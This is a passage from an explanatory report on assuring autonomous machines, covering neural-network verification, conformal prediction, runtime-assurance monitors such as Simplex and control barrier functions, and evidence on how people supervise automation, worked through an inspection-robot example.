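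The team verified these networks and, separately, parts of the closed loop, and compared their model of the vehicle with simulations. They also used online reachability, which means recalculating during the mission where the vehicle could go. This is a sensible way to account for an uncertain environment, including currents that nobody can predict beforehand. But a steering proof that assumes the pipe's position is known to within half a metre needs to be backed by a guarantee of that accuracy. Showing that a network's labels stay the same under a little sonar noise does not provide this guarantee, because the labels may have been wrong without the noise. The case is better evidence that engineers can use these methods side by side than that the vehicle as a whole is safe.

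### No formula for a person

The same difficulty is the main objection to neural-network proofs for cameras. In ACAS Xu, each input has a physical meaning, so "the other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as limits on an angle and a distance. Similar limits can't be written for the inspection robot's camera, because there is no definition of a person in terms of pixel values.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one picture x that people have labelled and show that the network gives the same answer for every picture x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount δ. This is useful against sensor noise and adversaries who make tiny alterations, but the proof does not cover pictures of a different worker or of the same worker kneeling.

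The disturbances in these proofs can be very small. MetaRoom, a set of 100 competition problems, concerns indoor robots whose camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. At full speed, the inspection robot covers that distance in about seven millionths of a second. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems.

Allowing for larger disturbances can reduce a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers for ten kinds of object that developers had trained specifically to be easy to verify. If each pixel may change by 2 brightness levels out of 255, one of these networks classifies 84% of ordinary test pictures correctly and is provably robust on 66%. For changes of 8 levels, the figures for the same design fall to 57% and 35%. A robot that recognised only 57% of workers would be no use to the plant, even if its robustness had been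 proved.

A more ambitious approach replaces the missing definition with a second network that generates pictures. Researchers joined such a generator to the controller of an aircraft that steers by camera along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Engineers can then check every position in a range instead of every pixel, and nine tools solved all 60 problems of this kind. The proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, so it does not apply when the camera sees a puddle or a parked truck that the generator never draws. This still improves on proofs about pixel noise, provided someone has compared the generated pictures with real ones.

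### Statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction gives up certainty, and in return it needs only labelled pictures rather than a definition. Suppose the plant collects 999 pictures of workers, each from a different meeting, that the developer did not use for training. Each picture gets a score, equal to 1 minus the network's confidence that it shows a person, so that a high score means the network nearly missed someone. For n pictures and a tolerated miss rate α, let q be the k-th smallest score, where

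k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the robot then treats everything with a score of at most q as a person, the next worker satisfies

P(score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

For a miss rate of 1%, k is 990. If the 990th score is 0.7, the robot should stop whenever the network is at least 30% confident that it sees someone. If the new picture comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. This works for any network, however large or badly trained, but a bad one will often mistake coats for people and stop the robot unnecessarily.

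The guarantee is an average over workers, so if one picture in 100 shows someone kneeling, the network could miss half of those people and 0.5% of everyone else and still meet it. As with testing for rare events, guaranteeing a very low miss rate also takes a lot of data. To guarantee at most one miss in a million meetings, the plant would need at least 999,999 pictures, because with fewer, k is greater than n and the only safe rule is to stop for everything.

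Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, offer conformal methods, and NNV's developers say their conformal method scales better to large networks than their exact methods. When a tool applies a conformal method to a region of inputs, the probability it gives is for an input drawn at random from that region, so it does not cover an input chosen by an adversary searching for the worst case.

The guarantee lapses when conditions change, because a new picture is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. Suppose the plant starts a night shift, and in the dimmer light the network's confidence falls below 30% for one worker in ten. The robot now misses ten times as many people as the guarantee allows, but the calculation doesn't show this because q still comes from the daytime pictures. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most d, the miss rate is at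 most α + d. But estimating d requires pictures from the night shift, and with enough of those the plant can calculate a new q instead.

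## Limiting an unproven system while it runs

The inspection robot's camera software could become much worse at recognising workers when the night shift starts, and earlier proofs and tests would not correct its errors. Runtime assurance is designed for software that will sometimes be wrong, so engineers only have to prove that the simpler monitor and backup that protect against its errors work.

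### The Simplex design

In a tutorial on the subject, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a widely used arrangement called Simplex. Its parts, with the robot's equivalents, are:

- a primary controller, which does the job but which nobody has fully verified (the camera software and the route planner)
- a backup controller, which performs a simple manoeuvre that engineers have checked (full braking)
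- a monitor, which watches for an approaching violation of a limit (the laser scanner and its software)
- a switch, which passes either the primary controller's command or the backup's to the motors.

Many times a second, the monitor calculates what state the machine would be in a moment later if it followed the primary controller's proposed command. If that state is safe, the monitor passes the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

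The monitor must allow only states from which the backup can still reach safety without breaking a limit on the way, and can then stay safe. A system that has not yet broken a limit may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no driver or computer could prevent the crash.

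This condition lets the design guarantee that the machine stays within its limits. Let S be the set of states that the monitor allows. Suppose that no state in S breaks a limit, and that the machine stays in S whenever the backup controls it. If the machine starts in S, every step keeps it there, because the monitor has either checked that the proposed command leads to another state in S or handed control to the backup. Membership in S is an invariant, like the braking inequality for the robot and the pallet. The argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so it applies to a neural network, a human pilot or a language model.

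For a robot that drives and brakes, it is practical to work out S in advance as a formula. For an aircraft, it is often easier to simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly on board and check that the predicted path breaks no limit and ends somewhere the aircraft can remain. Longer predictions are more sensitive to errors in the model. With this method, even the backup can be unproven software, because the aircraft can always follow the last plan that passed the check.

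The switch also needs a rule for giving control back. If the robot released its brake the moment a worker was 3.29 m away, it might brake, release and brake again several times a second. The plant could require the worker to be at least 4 m away before release, or wait for a person to reset the robot.

### When the robot must brake

The calculation that gave the braking requirement its 3.28 m works for other figures too. At speed v, with delay τ, braking b and a worker walking towards it at speed w, the robot has to start responding at a distance of

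D = vτ + v²/(2b) + w(τ + v/b).

The first two terms are the robot's own stopping distance and the last is how far the worker walks in that time.

Now suppose the delay is really 0.6 s, perhaps because the scanner's software shares a busy computer, or that a wet floor halves the braking:

| Conditions | Robot stops in | Worker covers | Trigger needed | Robot's speed at contact with a 3.28 m trigger |
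|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 1.20 m, 1.3 s | 2.08 m | 3.28 m | 0 |
| Delay of 0.6 s | 1.65 m, 1.6 s | 2.56 m | 4.21 m | 0.71 m/s |
| Wet floor | 1.95 m, 2.3 s | 3.68 m | 5.63 m | 0.87 m/s |
| Both | 2.40 m, 2.6 s | 4.16 m | 6.56 m | 1.13 m/s |

(The last column assumes that the worker keeps walking without noticing the robot.)

The robot and the worker approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so they get 31 cm closer with every extra tenth of a second of delay. The official should therefore ask who measured the delay, and whether the robot's computers were running their full normal workload at the time.

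Lowering the robot's speed may be a better remedy than lengthening the trigger distance. At 0.9 m/s, a 3.28 m trigger is enough even on the wet floor. On a dry floor, the robot could also stop in time for the worker who steps out from behind a tank 2 m ahead. However, its driving would take two-thirds longer.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch applies the backup fully or not at all. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a function h of the machine's state that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The controller must always satisfy

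dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but no faster than γ times its current size, so the machine has to approach the boundary more and more slowly. At the boundary itself, h is zero and the margin may not shrink at all. Solving the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which never falls below zero if the machine started in a safe state.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, explains how to use this as a filter. For a machine whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the inequality becomes

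∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u + γh(x) ≥ 0.

The inequality is linear in u, so a computer can quickly find the permitted command closest to the one requested. A request that already satisfies the inequality goes through unchanged. The function h is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, the machine can carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Simplex has the same requirement in another form, since its backup must always be able to work.

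Suppose the inspection robot has to stop short of a pallet, h is the distance it has left, and the command is its speed v. Then dh/dt is −v and the inequality becomes v ≤ γh. If γ is 1 per second, a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s starts slowing 1.5 m before the stopping point. It may drive at 1 m/s with 1 m left and at 0.5 m/s with 0.5 m left. The braking is hardest at the start, when it reaches the robot's limit of 1.5 m/s². The formula looks just as valid if γ is 3, but it then lets the robot keep its full speed until 0.5 m remains. The robot needs 0.75 m to brake, so it would overshoot.

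Even the lower value leaves out the 0.3 s delay, so a real filter needs extra margin. *Safe-SDL* notes that the guarantee assumes continuous observation and control, whereas laboratory equipment receives separate instructions and takes time to carry them out. The paper therefore also proposes simulating each operation and checking it against the limits before execution.

### The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

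The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

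Auto GCAS is a Simplex design that simulates its backup on board. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system builds a profile of the highest terrain ahead and constantly recalculates the path a recovery would take. If that path would hit the profile, the system starts the recovery. On the F-16 the recovery is always the same, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, which makes it easier to check in advance and familiar to pilots.

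DefenceTalk quotes a count of 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which a pilot flew a working F-16 into the ground, killing 24 people. In tests that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system performed 1,670 recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. By the arithmetic for failure-free records, this rules out a failure rate above about one in 560, if the tests resembled real emergencies. By 2016, the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved four pilots. An undated article on the trade site Defence Blog quotes the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, as saying it had saved ten pilots and nine aircraft. The system remains in service, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician maintaining it in March 2026.

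A save is persuasive evidence when the pilot was unconscious, because it is fairly clear what would have happened otherwise. But the tally does not include failures, so to estimate how often the protection fails, an official would also need to know how many protected aircraft have still hit the ground.

### Flights of the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for testing autonomous flight. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report 14 tests of a filter on this aircraft during five flights in September 2024. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

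The filter predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now, a level 180-degree turn, and takes h to be the smallest margin along that path. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

for positive h, where β is a constant. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. This avoids the sudden change of a switch, and it also avoids computing how h varies with every part of the aircraft's state, which takes too long for a detailed aircraft model.

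The pilot deliberately tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and descend through a floor at 18,700, and banked towards a boundary that the aircraft was not allowed to cross. The filter kept the aircraft within every altitude limit and boundary. It also kept its own commands within the acceleration limits of 0.2 and 4 g, but the aircraft exceeded those limits by fractions of a g because its real response was more complicated than the model represented. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude limits.

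These results support the method, with some reservations. Fourteen successes out of 14 are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, even if the tests were typical of ordinary flying. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the filter did not prevent this because nobody had given it a limit related to speed. Singletary also runs a company that develops such safety technology.

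A human flew the aircraft in all these tests, so the tests do not show how well the filter works with a learned controller. The filter's guarantee holds in theory whoever gives the commands, but a neural network might change its commands faster than a pilot would and expose delays that the model behind the guarantee leaves out. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a barrier-function filter with a neural-network controller, but only in simulation, using flight data to build a detailed model of the same aircraft. The filter steered the simulated aircraft away from another aircraft.

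### Several limits at once

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues say that the first edition is based on Simplex and that the second allows other kinds of filter. The approach relies on verifying the monitor, the backup and the switch, so that an operator can use a primary controller that could never meet the usual certification standards by itself.

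The design in F3269 can have several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Each may be correct by itself and still conflict with another. One existing system deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it may climb away from the ground into forbidden airspace. A single backup that handles all the dangers together can respond better, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer to develop. The X-62A used the same level turn as its backup for both altitude and airspace. An official reviewing a design with several backups should ask what happens when two are needed at once.

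### A separate safety function for a nuclear robot

*Safe-ROS* applies the idea to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot. A small agent monitors the laser readings and has one plan, which is to stop the robot if anything is closer than 5 cm. While the agent signals a stop, another program between the navigation software and the motors replaces every speed command with zero.

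The team used model checking to prove that if the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. They used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs automatically, to prove that a model of the intermediate program always gives the stop request priority. The robot stopped whenever it detected something within the threshold, both in simulation and in a laboratory, where the team moved cones and barrels into its path.

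The word "eventually" leaves a serious gap because it sets no deadline, as the developers acknowledge. The proof about the agent also doesn't cover stopping distance. With the inspection robot's delay and brakes, a robot could stop within 5 cm only if it was moving slower than about 0.14 m/s. The proof would still hold for a robot moving ten times as fast, which would hit the wall. The safety function and the navigation software were also not fully separate, because they shared a laser sensor and a computer. The developers intend to separate them fully, and should, since a frozen computer could otherwise disable both.

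### A monitor with bad information

In all these designs, the monitor depends on its own sensors, which is the most obvious objection to them. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). If a new mast is missing from the database, nothing prompts the system to avoid it.

Designers can make a monitor check its inputs, for example by looking for missing signals and implausible values. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it needs has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This default makes sense when a pilot is there to fly. The inspection robot has no pilot, so its brake should engage if the scanner fails. A dirty scanner window is harder to detect, because the scanner may keep reporting plausible distances.

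The monitor can also allow for ordinary error by treating the robot's position as a range and requiring the backup to work from every point in it. If the scanner may be wrong by 10 cm, the trigger distance increases from 3.28 to 3.38 m. A second kind of sensor also helps if the same steam or dust does not blind both.

These replies do not remove the objection, but runtime assurance still gives engineers an easier problem, because they can specify and test a distance measurement without defining what counts as a person.

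The quality of the primary controller also matters, because the hardware behind the safety proof sometimes fails. Hobbs and colleagues count it as an advantage that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change that controller. But suppose the scanner and brake fail on one occasion in 10,000, independently of the camera. If the camera software drives at a worker in one meeting out of 1,000, the robot has one harmful contact in 10 million hours. If an update raises that to one meeting in ten, the robot has one in 100,000 hours, ten times the plant's limit, although the proof has not changed. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to some existing confidence in the primary controller rather than replace it. The plant should count how often the scanner has to intervene, because a rising count is an early warning.

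### Roles with no safe stopping state

A guarantee requires only a set of states in which the machine can remain. A robot can meet this condition by stopping, but an aircraft would fall if it stopped and needs another option. Hobbs and colleagues mention aircraft that circle in clear airspace and spacecraft that drift around a target on a safe orbit without using their engines. The mine-inspection drones that Farrell and colleagues describe respond to a lost signal by retracing their route and landing.

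These safe states are often temporary. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, so the monitor has to keep enough fuel in reserve to land, and something has to be able to land the aircraft. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by returning control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. Returning control to an unproven controller that has just flown the aircraft toward a mountain is less reassuring.

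No backup can make the situation safe after some actions, such as releasing a weapon that nobody can recall, redirect or disarm. The monitor must therefore check before release, when the backup is not to fire, that the release is acceptable and will still be acceptable on impact. If nobody can define this as a measurable limit, runtime assurance offers no guarantee for the decision, and the official needs other grounds for delegating it or should refuse.

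Stopping is not always safe, even for ground robots. *Safe-ROS* notes that a robot may stop beside a hazard. The inspection robot could also stop in front of an emergency exit, so its hazard analysis should cover both whether it stops and where.

### Too many interventions

A monitor that assumes the worst about everything will rarely miss a hazard, but it will stop the machine too often for much work to get done. If the plant set the trigger at 6.56 m to cover a slow response on a wet floor, the robot would stop for every pallet at the far end of the aisle. In simulation, the *Safe-ROS* safety function stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot further from walls. A rule that forbids all movement within 5 cm of a wall can also trap the robot, because once it has stopped 4 cm away, it is not allowed to back up.

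People respond to unnecessary interventions by disabling the protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study of what counts as interfering, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For low flying, pilots can also choose a setting with smaller margins, which gives them less protection.

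Waiting until the last moment to intervene leaves little allowance for a slow computer or a wet runway, so it is usually better to improve the information than to reduce the margin. If the inspection robot's scanner could reliably show that an object was still and would stay still, the trigger distance could be 1.2 m instead of 3.28 m. That is a reasonable assumption for a pallet, but a worker standing with their back to the robot may turn round and start walking.

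Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the job or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. The extra components cost money, need their own evidence, and add new ways for the system to fail or for an attacker to get in. The inspection robot may not need a neural network if the plant can accept a speed of 0.14 m/s and a painted lane.

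## How well people supervise and work with autonomous systems

Runtime assurance often ends with a handover to a person. Auto GCAS returns the aircraft to its pilot after a recovery, and the inspection robot stops and asks its remote operator. A developer may also treat a person as a separate safeguard who watches the machine and catches whatever the other protections miss. That person has to notice the problem, understand it and act in the time available. Accident investigations and experiments suggest that people often fail to do this, and that the design of the job can make failure more or less likely.

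### Watching a machine that rarely fails

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera inside it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

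| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian, but then keeps changing its classification of her and discards her previous path each time |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but its design suppresses hard braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
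| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calls this inattention automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it seldom fails. It cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, including a finding that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

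As a result, a supervisor can catch a smaller share of a machine's failures as the machine becomes more reliable. Suppose an update makes a machine fail a tenth as often, but its supervisor, who now has less to do, catches only 50% of the failures instead of 90%. Uncaught failures then fall by only half.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, assuming ideal sensors. The factory braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

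Uber's system suppressed hard braking partly so that the operator could take control, while the operator was evidently relying on the system to drive. The reliance was circular, as in the contracts between the robot's camera and its navigation software.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. These changes are sensible, but a camera can detect where someone is looking more easily than whether they are paying attention.

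### Time to take over

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond. The operator looked up about a second before impact, which left too little time.

Earlier on the same trip, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. One takeover by one driver proves little about drivers in general. Before the crash, however, the system did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, so she would have had to notice the pedestrian herself to respond in time. Taking 3 seconds to respond would also have used most or all of the time available. Good results from takeovers that follow an alert therefore do not show that a supervisor will catch failures that come without one, because the supervisor must also detect the problem.

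A person taking over from an autonomous vehicle has to take hold of the controls and also work out where the other vehicles are, what the machine was doing and which response is safe. In another incident that the NTSB lists, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. That takeover might have passed a trial that recorded only how quickly the operator grasped the wheel.

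### Losing track of the mode

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise it to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the second loss happened. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the two incidents.

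After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead.

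This is mode confusion, in which a person acts correctly for a mode the machine is not in. The tactical director was paying attention and had the authority to decide, but in automatic mode an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

The inspection robot has a similar weakness. After it stops for a person, it asks the operator what to do, but it drives on without an answer once its camera no longer detects anyone. An operator who thinks the robot always waits for an answer might tell a technician that it is safe to kneel in front of it. If the camera then fails to recognise the kneeling technician, the robot will try to move, and only the scanner will stop it. The plant could prevent this misunderstanding by adding a "hold" command that only a person can release, and by showing on the operator's screen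 what will make the robot move next.

### Too much reliance, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. People may follow a wrong suggestion, or fail to act because the machine did not prompt them.

The loss of the Tornado shows how an organisation can encourage this. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that the aircraft was returning to base in Kuwait when Patriot misidentified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. The equipment meant to identify the aircraft as friendly had also failed, although FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it appeared to the crew to be working. The British inquiry also named Patriot's criteria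 for classifying targets, the firing doctrine and the training as factors.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Army had trained Patriot's operators to trust the system's software, and that the system's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is about one mistaken engagement per 20,000 friendly sorties, but 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When real threats are this rare, many alarms from even a very accurate classifier are false, and an operator who knows only that the classifier is accurate will trust an alarm too much.

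People can also overreact to a visible error. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the fighting, although no more missiles came. Restricting fire at possible aircraft was a reasonable response to the accidents, but the rule also covered ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against those. With calibrated trust, the Air Force would have treated the two tasks differently, provided the batteries could reliably tell aircraft from missiles, which the F-18 incident puts in doubt.

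For the inspection robot's operator, relying too little on the camera is a more dangerous mistake than relying on it too much. The camera stops the robot for coats as well as people, and an operator who has dismissed 40 coats may dismiss a worker without looking properly. If the camera misses a worker, however, the robot does not alert the operator, who therefore has no chance to correct the error.

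### People and AI compared with either alone

Accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how often a person improves the result. Researchers study that by comparing people, machines and combinations of the two on the same task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences by Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A g of −0.23 means the combination did worse by about a quarter of that spread.

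| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |

(The gain for creating content could be due to chance, although its difference from the loss for decisions was statistically significant.)

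Two tasks in one of the experiments show the pattern in accuracy. Participants saw each case with the AI's prediction, and some also saw how accurate the AI was on cases of that type.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues offer a plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People working with the AI could have done better on both tasks. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, either the person or the AI, or both, would be right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. The pair came much closer to that limit with the birds.

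Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a follow-up limited to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human–AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, and people checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. But the studies barely overlap with the earlier ones, so the agreement is fairly strong evidence that the pattern is not limited to older AI.

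Still, these averages may not apply to supervisors. In more than 95% of the earlier systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is a different job from watching a machine for hours and stepping in. The results also varied widely between experiments, and accuracy counts every error equally. A supervisor who wrongly stops a robot ten times and prevents one serious injury would lower accuracy but might well be worth having. Real operators may also behave differently from experimental subjects. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, and most of those studies took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real conditions.

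The comparison shows that adding a person to a good machine does not always help, contrary to a common assumption. A person who can overrule the machine may make the result worse if the machine is better than the person at the whole task.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

A popular remedy is to have the machine explain its suggestions or display its confidence, so that people know when to doubt it. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither feature made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and they advised researchers to give such features less attention. In 2026, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more on their own performance when the AI gave an explanation.

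The newer result is encouraging, but it comes from an exploratory comparison between experiments that differed in other ways. It also does not show that explanations help people calibrate their trust. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person accept more of its suggestions will tend to raise their score, even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

To test whether explanations improve calibration or just make the machine more persuasive, an experimenter would randomly assign operators to see explanations or not, and count how often they accept right and wrong suggestions. If explanations raise acceptance from 80% to 90% for right suggestions and from 40% to 50% for wrong ones, they have made the machine more persuasive. Calibration requires operators to get better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, for example by accepting 90% of the right ones and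 only 20% of the wrong ones. Displaying the machine's confidence needs the same test, and the confidence figure must also be accurate.

### What people add

The Tempe crash also supports keeping a human supervisor, because people can recognise situations that a system's designers left out. The driving system could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a marked crosswalk because its developers had not included that case. An attentive driver would probably have seen her and avoided the crash or made it less severe.

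Hawley makes a similar point about Patriot, whose software could not reliably handle ambiguous situations. He writes that ambiguous cases fall to the operators, if they have the time and expertise. The Defense Science Board accordingly recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and aircraft. More control would therefore not have been enough without better information, because an operator who sees only the machine's conclusion has little basis for disagreeing with it.

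Hawley is more pessimistic and considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He reports that the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War, although near-autonomous operation demands more expertise. After the 2003 losses, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise similar incidents, but did not substantially lengthen their training.

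These views are easier to reconcile once the job is divided into tasks. People are a poor safeguard when they must watch for hours and respond within seconds, but a much better one when they have time to decide and information the machine lacks. The inspection robot's operator has the easier job, because the robot stands still while the operator decides. Research gives some support to dividing the work this way. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with better results relative to both people alone and whichever of people or AI performed better alone, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

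Another reason to keep a person involved is that someone must be responsible for what the machine does, but holding people responsible is fair only if they could have decided differently. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who had not stopped the missile that hit the F-18. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Having someone responsible also does not make an accident less likely, so the official should not count it as a safeguard.

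### Measuring joint performance

To find out whether a person helps, the developer needs results for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, on comparable cases. Suppose the success rates of two of these arrangements are p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arrangement needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

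decisions. Distinguishing the 69% and 73% for hotel reviews takes about 2,000 decisions for each arrangement, and distinguishing the 81% and 90% for birds takes about 240. Testing every arrangement on the same cases can reduce these numbers.

The formula is valid only if the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If 20 operators make 100 decisions each, and the correlation between one operator's decisions is 0.05, the 2,000 decisions provide only as much information as 2,000/(1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 336, independent ones. Recruiting more operators is therefore better than getting more decisions from each. The developer should also count dangerous errors separately, since overriding the camera when it has detected a worker matters far more than waiting when it has detected only a coat.

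### Measuring takeovers

A useful takeover trial puts an operator in a simulator for a long, ordinary shift and then makes the machine fail without warning. The developer records when the operator notices, when they respond and whether the machine reaches a safe state in time. An average response time is not enough, because some operators may be much slower than the average. If half the operators respond in 2 seconds and half in 6, the average is 4 seconds, but the slower half will be too late in a situation that allows only 4.

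The number of trials follows from the same reasoning as for clean operating hours. For 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least a given figure, the developer needs:

| Success rate | Trials, with no failure | Trials, with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

An operator who has been surprised once will expect it to happen again, so ideally each trial uses a different person. Many developers can find 59 trained operators, but finding 299 is expensive. In practice, an official will rarely have grounds to assume that a supervisor catches more than about 95% of silent failures, and the figure will often be lower. A supervisor who misses one failure in 20 would fall in the weakest of the four levels that IEC 61508 sets for protection needed no more than once a year. Such a supervisor would still reduce uncaught failures by a factor of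 20, as long as the conditions that make the machine fail, such as darkness, do not also stop the person from catching the failure.

### Measuring reliance when the machine is wrong

Suppose the plant gives the robot's operator new software that suggests whether the robot has stopped for a person or an object. In 1,000 requests, the suggestion is wrong 50 times. Two operators might do as follows:

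| | Right suggestions accepted (of 950) | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 50) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
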